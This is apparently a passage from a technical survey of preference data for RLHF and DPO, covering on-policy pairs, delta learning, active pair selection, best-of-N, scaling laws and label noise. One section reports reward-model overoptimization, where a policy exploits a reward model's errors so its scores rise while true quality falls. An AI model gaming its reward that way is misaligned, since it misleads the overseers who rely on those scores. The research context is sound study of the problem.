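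Old comparisons can become less useful when the policy stops making the mistakes they record. Suppose annotators spent a month rejecting sunset explanations that used the word "attenuates". Once the policy has stopped using such words, those pairs provide little information about its current choices, such as whether to include an analogy. The reward model must also score new kinds of responses that are missing from its comparison data. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a second round on static pairs added 0.1 points for Llama, while new pairs from the updated model added 12.8.

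Lambert says the need for on-policy data is not well documented. He points out that Llama 2 and early versions of Claude went through several rounds of collection and training. Their developers thought this was worthwhile, but they did not test how much they would have gained by spending the same money on comparisons of older responses.

### Learning from two weak responses

The chosen response in a pair may not need to be better than what the model being trained can already write. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two weak responses, even if imitating the better one would make the model worse.

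The first test of this used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially averaged 5.9. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. DPO taught the model to add headings rather than to aim for three. If annotators slightly favour longer answers or more lists, training could exaggerate that preference in the same way.

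Geng and colleagues' main experiment used about 271,000 prompts from Tulu 3. For each prompt, they treated a response from Qwen 2.5 3B as the chosen one and a response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the rejected one, without having a person or AI judge check which was better. They then used DPO to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had already had supervised fine-tuning.

| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
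|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The 3B model averaged 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to train, and the 1.5B model averaged 45.8. The original Tulu 3 data cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgements and included responses from models with 70 billion parameters or more. About a third of the total gain from the best pairing came from AlpacaEval 2, but mathematics and truthfulness scores also rose by more than 10 points each.

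Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the difference between the paired models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suggest that both responses in those pairs were far better than what the 8B model could write, and that DPO made both less likely.

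Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same model but concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap. They scored UltraFeedback responses with a reward model and built datasets that varied one property at a time.

| Change to the pairs | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, with the gap held at about 3.5 | 8.7 |
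| Better chosen responses, with the gap held at about 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Wider gap (1.9 to 3.5), same chosen responses | 1.4 |
| Wider gap (1.3 to 4.5), same chosen responses | 0.8 |

Both studies found that widening an already large gap adds little, but their results differ on how much it helps to improve the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues found that the benefit levels off once the chosen responses are as good as the model's own. The low-quality responses in the other study may have been worse than the model's own, which would explain most of the difference.

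Pan and colleagues also derived a formula that helps to explain how weak pairs can work. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The change in a response's probability depends only on how common it is among the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if a response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, training multiplies its probability by 1,024 relative to a response that is equally common in both. Pan and colleagues also state that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that is missing from the data, but this can't hold for a real neural network, because training on one response changes parameters that affect the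 others. In the headings experiment, for example, the model learned to write responses unlike any in its training data.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

Active selection means choosing new comparisons based on what a reward model has learned from earlier ones. Melikidze and colleagues built *ActiveUltraFeedback* to compare ways of doing this. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the system works as follows:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each write a response.
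2. Twenty small networks, built on top of an existing reward model, score every response. The average is the predicted score, and the spread shows how uncertain the prediction is.
3. A selection rule uses these predictions to pick two responses.
4. An AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, rates both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one.
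5. After every 64 prompts, the small networks train again on the comparisons collected so far.

Each response's plausible scores range from the predicted score minus a multiple of the spread to the predicted score plus that multiple. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random score from each response's range and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one response's range and the bottom of the other's. Both rules therefore tend to select pairs that differ widely in quality, and they sometimes select responses whose scores are uncertain.

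The team compared these two rules with seven others. For each rule, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. Gains are on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column shows the average gain across four benchmarks, and the reward-model column shows the gain on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Pair selected | Average quality gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
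| Random | Any two | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, and one of the others | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 3.3 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain result | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two responses that could be the best | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
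| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | Probable best and probable worst | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For DPO, the five rules with gaps of 1.0 or less produced small gains, and the four with larger gaps did much better. Rules that search for the best response did badly because they kept pairing two excellent responses. 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better DPO results than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by any of the three rules with gaps of 0.5 or less.

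Reward models behaved differently, needing about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset collected without active selection. DeltaQwen gave the best DPO result but raised the reward model's score by only 0.100, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. The same contrast appeared with three other prompt collections, where DeltaQwen raised the score by 0.085 to 0.153 and random pairs by 0.223 to 0.360.

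A quality gap can be enough for DPO, which only has to move one policy in a useful direction. A reward model has to judge responses from many sources, including ones that fall between the 32B and 0.6B models' responses in quality. If the same model always wins, the reward model can lower its loss by learning to recognise that model's style. Melikidze and colleagues also blame a lack of variety. The InfoMax result supports this explanation, since its pairs had small quality gaps but came from many models, and its reward-model gain was 0.297. However, DeltaQwen always labelled the larger model's response as the winner, while the judge labelled the random pairs, so wrong labels may explain some of the difference.

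The gap needed for DPO looks larger in *ActiveUltraFeedback* than in the work of Geng and colleagues, where results levelled off at 0.55, but the two figures aren't comparable. Geng and colleagues measured the difference between two models' average ratings. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the judge first picks the better response in each random pair, so the average gap would be above zero even if all 30 models were equally good.

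A test with smaller pools shows that variety also matters for DPO when the rule is DRTS.

| Models in the pool | DPO gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

Drawing responses from ten models of very different sizes worked much better than drawing them from the 15 largest, presumably because the largest models wrote too few poor responses to contrast with the good ones. A smaller pool also avoids the need to generate 30 responses for every comparison.

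Repeating the process with five random seeds made the advantage of active selection less certain. The average reward-model gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. These runs may have used settings tuned for DPO, but they leave little evidence that active selection improves reward models trained on the full set of prompts. The average DPO gains were also slightly lower than before, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, but more than double the gain from random pairs.

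The training method matters too. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, the simple UltraFeedback rule and DRTS both gained 0.181 on the full dataset. The system's small networks also use a reward model already trained on many other comparisons. A developer working in a new language or a specialist field might not have such a good reward model, and might need more pairs.

Finally, active selection can make an AI judge's errors worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that errors that balance out in ordinary sampling may not balance out when a rule selects the pairs. Suppose a judge overrates lists in recipes and underrates them in essays. These errors might balance out over a random mix of prompts, but if a rule mostly selected pairs with lists in recipes, the reward model would learn that people like lists.

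### Why a larger N does not always help

Best-of-$N$ is a simpler way to create a gap. A model writes $N$ responses. The best becomes the chosen response, and the rejected response is either the worst or one picked at random from the rest. When $N$ is 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns from pairs in which the preferred response is the best of $N$ samples. In the simplest version, the rejected response is a separate random sample from the same model. Raising $N$ then widens the score gaps that the reward model learns. If one response is better than 80% of what the model writes and another is better than 40%, the gap between their scores grows by about $\log(0.8/0.4)$, or 0.69, each time $N$ increases by one. Wider gaps make errors from limited data less likely to reverse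 the order of the two responses.

However, a larger $N$ also narrows the range of responses that are chosen. The chosen response falls outside the model's top quarter 56% of the time when $N$ is 2 ($0.75^2$), but only 1% of the time when $N$ is 16. The dataset then contains almost no comparisons between two middling responses, so the reward model has to infer their order.

Simulations confirmed the trade-off. A large $N$ was better for small datasets, but from 8,192 pairs upwards an $N$ of 2 did at least as well. With 131,072 pairs, an $N$ of 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than an $N$ of 8. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model supplying the labels, a larger $N$ again did better with few pairs, but with more pairs a smaller $N$ only matched it.

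Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, for example when people supply them. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with an $N$ of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with an $N$ of 2. Using a quarter as many pairs doesn't cut the labelling fourfold, though, because somebody also has to find the best of each 16 responses. Pukdee and colleagues say that a knockout tournament can do this in at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, or four, but it actually takes 15 comparisons over four rounds.

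| | N = 2 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Responses generated | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Comparisons needed to find the winners | 8,192 | 30,720 |

With human annotators, the larger $N$ would therefore take almost four times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Asking annotators to pick the best of 16 at once would take fewer clicks, but they would still read twice as many responses in total. A developer could also train on all 15 comparisons from each tournament, including the pairs of middling responses that best-of-$N$ discards. The recommendation makes more sense if an existing reward model first narrows the candidates to two for the annotator to compare.

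The quality of the candidates matters as well as their number. Pukdee and colleagues found that the learned gap between two responses grows faster with $N$ when the model often writes responses of intermediate quality. In a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it. For school mathematics, adding more top-scoring responses also reduced accuracy, probably because the reward model was trained on fewer plausible but wrong solutions.

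### Tests with human annotators

None of the experiments above on delta learning, on-policy data, *ActiveUltraFeedback* or best-of-$N$ collected new human comparisons. Their labels came from reward models, AI judges or the sizes of the models. On AlpacaEval data, the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with people only 62.7% of the time.

There is better evidence from human annotators about near-equal pairs. Gooding and Mansoor's least accurate reward model was the one trained only on contested pairs. But Stiennon and colleagues' reward model got worse without low-confidence choices, so hard pairs can be useful when mixed with easier ones.

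Large gaps might help more with human labels than with AI labels, because people contradict each other on close pairs while an AI judge tends to give the same answer each time. But they might help less if the judge's ratings differ because of a false claim deep in a long answer, which a person can find hard to spot. A direct test would have comparable annotators label 5,000 random pairs and 5,000 pairs that DRTS selected for the same prompts. The total is about a quarter of the number of comparisons in HelpSteer3, so a developer that already buys human preference data could afford the test.

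## How much more data helps

If annotators rank four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, the dataset contains 40,000 responses and 10,000 annotator decisions. Each decision is a ranking that puts six pairs in order, so a developer could truthfully describe the dataset as 10,000 rankings or 60,000 preference pairs. But 60,000 separate comparisons, each on a new prompt, would take six times as many prompts and decisions and three times as many responses.

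The same data can therefore appear in different papers with different sizes. The Tulu 3 team made about 383,000 pairs from UltraFeedback by using every combination of responses. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took two pairs per prompt that shared no responses, and got about 100,000. *Llama 2* lists OpenAI's summary data as 176,625 comparisons, but Stiennon and colleagues counted 64,832. Neither paper explains the difference, though some of it may come from the evaluation data that OpenAI also released.

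Repeated questions also inflate label counts. Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of their questions to five people each and counted every answer, so their 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 different questions.

Some collections consist of votes from users rather than hired annotators. Wang and colleagues used votes on answers in a public forum. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users of the Arena site by January 2024. *DSArena* (2026), which covers a similar site for AI data analysts, reports 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months. Both sites collected votes to rank models rather than to train them.

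| Dataset | Year | Size | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2019 | 60,000 | Choices of the best of four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | Choices between two summaries |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,207 | Prompts, each with a ranking of four to nine responses |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Choices between two responses |
| *Chatbot Arena* | 2024 | About 240,000 | Votes between two models |
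| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | 40,476 | Pairs, each combining three judgements |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 233,319 | Choices of the best of four |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | About 15 million | Pairs built from forum votes |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | 40 million | Pairs from public datasets, mostly not labelled by people |
| *DSArena* | 2026 | 2,038 | Votes between two models |

### Size tests from 2019 to 2023

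Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or descriptive style. Training on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 four-way choices gave similar results, and performance fell only with fewer than 5,000. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices to the one trained on 20,000 about 48% of the time for cheerfulness and 47% for description. A pretrained model can already tell cheerful text from gloomy text, so it mainly had to learn from the choices which kind people wanted.

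Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 choices. The table shows how often annotators preferred the model trained on 60,000.

| Model trained on 60,000 choices, against | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 30,000 | 40% | 62% |
| Model trained on 15,000 | 79% | 47% |

These results don't consistently rise or fall with the amount of data. Each comparison used 1,024 texts, so the margin of error from the choice of texts is only about 3 percentage points, and the inconsistency likely comes from variation between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues note that repeating each run with human labels would have been expensive. They also report clear benefits from more data on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary. Their results support this for Reddit posts, but for news articles the model trained on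 15,000 choices had the highest average score of the three.

Stiennon and colleagues measured the reward model directly, which avoids the randomness of policy training. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

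Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, so it added about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, a million comparisons would add another 4.3 points, about the same as making the reward model five times larger. A larger model needs more compute to run but no extra annotation. The trend can't continue forever, though, because annotators disagree. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

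*Llama 2* reports retraining its reward models as weekly batches of comparisons arrived. Accuracy had not levelled off after more than a million comparisons, and the paper concludes that more annotation would help. It also argues that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model, but later experiments give reasons to doubt this.

### More data allows more optimization

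A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, so that its scores from the reward model keep rising while the true quality of its responses falls. This problem is called overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how dataset size affects it, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of annotators. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels, optimized against the smaller models, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

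With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues say this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

The improvement came from new comparisons rather than longer training. One pass through four times as much data raised the true score substantially, while making four passes through the original data instead of one didn't change it.

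Gao and colleagues describe the true gain from choosing the best of $N$ responses as

$$R(d) = d\,(u - v\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The constants $u$ and $v$ depend on the reward model. At first the gain rises with $d$, but it peaks at $d = u/2v$, with a height of $u^2/4v$, and then falls. If extra data halved $v$ and left $u$ unchanged, the policy could move twice as far from its starting point before the peak and would gain twice as much. In the experiments, more data did raise the true scores and reduce overoptimization. But $u$ and $v$ changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, and the researchers did not find a formula for the effect of dataset size.

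### The square-root-logarithm law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their theory makes simplifying assumptions. Every possible response has a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a new prompt with probability $p$, and the policy has to pick a relevant one. Without comparisons, its expected score is $\mu$. The gain $\Delta$ is how far $M$ comparisons can raise that expected score.

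1. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The policy knows nothing about any other response, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average.
2. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to the new prompt.
3. At best, the comparisons reveal which of those relevant responses has the highest score. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected lead of the best response over the mean.

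That lead grows slowly because very high scores are rare in a normal distribution. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. For a general bound, let $Z$ be the lead of the best of $k$ draws. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,E[Z]} \le E\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le k\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[Z] \le \log k/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2\log k}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$. With $2pM$ in place of $k$, plus 1 to allow for prompts with no relevant compared response, the limit set by the data is

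$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

The largest divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows, $K$, sets a second limit on the gain. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, raising their average by $s$ requires a divergence of at least $s^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the scores. For best-of-$N$ selection, the usual formula for the divergence is $K = \log N - (N-1)/N$. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a divergence of 1.84, which limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations. The actual average gain with perfect scores is 1.77 standard deviations.

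The smaller of the two limits applies:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get close to this bound by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair once. For example, 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 responses completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant response. This plan covers far fewer than $2M$ responses, but taking the square root of a number only halves its logarithm, so the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when $M$ and $K$ are large. The same growth rate holds when annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

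It makes sense to increase $K$ and the number of comparisons together. If $K$ stays near $\log(pM)$, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from roughly ten times as many responses. If only the number of comparisons grows, the extra data eventually stops helping. Increasing $K$ alone leads to overoptimization.

### Testing the law with 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They took 1,000 prompts from public Arena data, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 600 responses to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the judge's comparisons.

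To evaluate each reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of $N$ responses to each of 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192. They recorded the judge's peak score across values of $N$, then fitted several formulas, each with two free constants, to the peaks from ten dataset sizes. The table shows the share of the variation ($R^2$) that each formula explained for the smallest reward model.

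| Growth formula | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. It distinguishes less well between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models, but there was no significant difference for the smallest. In the noisy condition, where random errors changed 33.6% of the labels, gains grew at about the same slow rate.

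The next table shows what the formula implies for a developer who is thinking of buying more data.

| Comparisons | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.628 | – |
| 10,000 | 3.035 | 0.407 |
| 100,000 | 3.393 | 0.358 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.717 | 0.324 |

To predict the gain in reward, a developer has to multiply these increases by a constant fitted to the models and judge. The ratio between the increases doesn't depend on that constant. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million adds 90% as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, but it takes 900,000 new comparisons instead of 90,000. At $10 each, that is $9 million instead of $900,000. The last row goes beyond the 300,000 comparisons in the experiment.

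### Limits of the law

The judge was a reward model, so the noisy labels contained only random error. Human labels also contain systematic errors, such as a preference for length, and more labels of the same kind reinforce these errors. A reward model may also imitate another reward model more easily than it can imitate a group of people.

The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 prompts in the smallest dataset to the full pool of 1,000 in the largest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. Here 10,000 comparisons covered only about 33 prompts, while in a typical human dataset they might cover nearly 10,000. Hou and colleagues found that new prompts help reward models more than new responses do, so the first 10,000 human comparisons could help more than this curve suggests.

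The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. But a real reward model can learn from one pair of sunset explanations that children need simple words, then apply this to a response it has never seen. The reward models in the experiment could succeed only by generalizing in this way, because the test prompts were all new. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of how well the data carry over to new prompts, but they don't estimate it or include it in the formula they fit. The bound therefore doesn't strictly limit what a real reward model can achieve, and the law is better supported as a description of the measurements.

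Finally, the researchers selected among existing responses instead of training a policy. They also checked a second method, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning by giving high-scoring responses more weight, and the law fitted about equally well. For both methods, they assumed that the developer stops at the peak of the judge's score, which a developer without such a judge can't see.

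Full training may benefit less. In Hou and colleagues' experiments on reasoning tasks, PPO gained much less than picking the best of several responses with the same reward model. After the early stage of policy training, more data improved performance only marginally, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good training prompts are scarce. Both results concern the prompts used to train the policy, which need no human comparisons.

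### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues tested much larger datasets using votes that people had already cast. They paired two answers to the same question on the forum network StackExchange and treated the one with more votes as chosen. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs and tested them on three kinds of judgement using the ordinary reward-model loss.

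| Kind of judgement | Example | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting an error or an irrelevant answer behind good writing | Loss fell for models of every size |
| Objective | Recognising correct mathematics or code | Loss fell consistently for the 72B model, weakly or not at all for smaller ones |
| Subjective | Predicting which chat response people or GPT-4 preferred | Loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose |

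Whether more data improved objective judgements depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of the six objective tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones. A developer with a small reward model could therefore buy more data and see no benefit, although a larger model would have learned from it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, their reward model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same where they preferred the longer one. The model thus relied less on length, which could lower its score on a test whose judges favour long answers.

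When the researchers controlled for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted Arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter one. But more training pairs still didn't help, and they say this remains unexplained. Style is an even weaker explanation for HelpSteer2, where trained annotators supplied the labels. Controlling for it barely changed those results, and the loss didn't fall there either.

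Disagreement between people also limits how far the loss can fall on subjective questions. When 73% of annotators prefer the simple sunset explanation, even a reward model that predicts exactly 73% has an average loss of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. For a question with a correct answer and reliable labels, the loss can fall almost to zero.

The forum pairs were still useful as preparation. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without first training them on the forum pairs. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy after a correction for style.

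| Later preference dataset | Arena votes, no forum training | Arena votes, with forum training | Mathematics, no forum training | Mathematics, with forum training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

In these two tests, forum training helped least with the largest dataset. The table also shows how little size alone may predict, since about 14 times as many pairs raised accuracy on Arena votes by only 0.4 points between the first two rows. The three datasets differ in prompts and labels as well as size, however, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. (The size of the third is also uncertain, because the paper's text says 800,000 but the dataset it links to has "80K" in its name.)

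### Whether subjective judgements improve with more data

The results from forum votes don't show that more data stops helping models predict subjective preferences in general. StackExchange voters mostly judge technical answers, while the tests measured how well the model predicted what other people prefer in a chat assistant. Accuracy did rise with more data when the training and test comparisons came from the same annotation project. Stiennon and colleagues gained about a point of accuracy with each doubling of the data, even though summary quality is partly a matter of taste, and accuracy on helpfulness judgements in *Llama 2* was still improving after more than a million comparisons.

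More data may also help if the reward model distinguishes between users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) represents each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of several shared reward functions. On the PRISM dataset, this method's predictions improved consistently as the training data grew. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every user, so it can't learn that one user likes detail and another doesn't, however many comparisons it is trained on.

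Wang and colleagues conclude that better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences would improve subjective judgement more than additional forum data would. Selecting informative pairs can also reduce the number needed, at least for DPO. But these curves may hold only for the data they were measured on, and Liu and colleagues found that extra pairs helped only after curation.

A developer can measure how accuracy changes with the amount of data in its own project by training reward models on a quarter, a half and all of the comparisons collected so far. The differences are small, so measuring them takes a large test set. If a reward model is about 70% accurate, the test set needs roughly 6,700 comparisons to bring the margin of error down to 1.1 percentage points, which is the gain Stiennon and colleagues found from doubling the data. Testing two models on the same comparisons reduces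 the number needed, because their predictions will match on most of them. The Llama 2 team set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch, or about 14,000 in total, which gives a margin of about 0.8 points.

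## Can a small clean dataset beat a large noisy one?

Many developers believe that ten thousand to a hundred thousand careful comparisons can train a better model than a much larger careless set. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, called the preference for carefully curated data "folk wisdom" that nobody had studied rigorously. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. Wrong labels reduce what each comparison teaches.
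2. Each further comparison adds less than the one before, so a small dataset gives up little.
3. Developers can afford to check their comparisons.
4. A small dataset can still cover the prompts that the finished model will receive.

### What random flips cost

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses trade places at random in a share $e$ of the records. If a careful annotator would choose response A with probability $p$, the record shows A with probability

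$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Any change in $p$ therefore changes $p'$ by only $1-2e$ times as much. With 10% flips, 80% of the signal remains. This drops to 30% with 35% flips and to zero with 50% flips, because the recorded preference is then random.

A clean label provides $p(1-p)$ of Fisher information about the score gap between two responses. For a label that may have flipped, the figure is

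$$I = (1-2e)^2\,\frac{\big[p(1-p)\big]^2}{p'(1-p')}$$

When people are almost evenly split, $p$ and $p'$ are both close to one half, and a noisy label carries about $(1-2e)^2$ times the information in a clean one. So $n$ noisy comparisons provide about as much information as $n(1-2e)^2$ clean ones.

| Comparisons | Share flipped | Value of each | Equivalent in clean comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
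| 20,000 | 10% | 0.64 | 12,800 |
| 100,000 | 35% | 0.09 | 9,000 |
| About 142,000 | 35% | 0.09 | 12,800 |

The small, clean dataset narrowly beats a noisy one five times its size. The noisy dataset would need only 42% more comparisons to match it.

Flips do more harm on clearer pairs. If 90% of careful annotators would choose A, a choice of B is rare and informative, but flips make it common. A comparison on such a pair keeps 39% of its value with 10% flips and 3.4% with 35% flips, so the noisy dataset would need about 227,000 comparisons to match the clean one.

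A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the DPO loss that does this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over the flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. It restores the size of the score gaps but doesn't recover the lost information, because dividing by $1-2e$ also magnifies the random variation between records. The 100,000 noisy comparisons therefore still provide only as much information as 9,000 clean ones.

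The same guide says that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. A near-even comparison keeps 81% of its value at a 5% flip rate and 36% at 20%, so even at 20%, a noisy dataset three times as large as a perfectly clean one would be worth more. If random flips are the only problem, the small dataset is better only when flips are very common or the large dataset isn't much larger.

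### Errors that do not cancel

The calculation assumes that every comparison is equally likely to flip. Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality, but annotators like longer responses enough to add 0.4 points per 100 words. If the responses in each pair differ by 100 words, the estimate of this effect has a standard error of about 0.02 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.002 with a million. The extra data makes the estimate more precise, but it stays near 0.4 when it should be zero. Ten thousand comparisons without this bias would give an estimate within a few hundredths of zero.

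Squaring $1-2e$ also discards its sign. If annotators get 60% of hard medical questions wrong, the formula values each comparison at 0.04, the same as if they got 40% wrong. But at 60% the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answers. The overall error rate can still look modest. It is 10.5% if these questions make up a tenth of the data and annotators err 5% of the time elsewhere.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models errors in this way, with a flip rate that depends on the content and on how the two responses relate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that shuffling the responses makes errors that favour one position on the screen equivalent to flips at a uniform rate. Shuffling can't do the same for errors that favour the longer response, because changing a response's position doesn't change its length.

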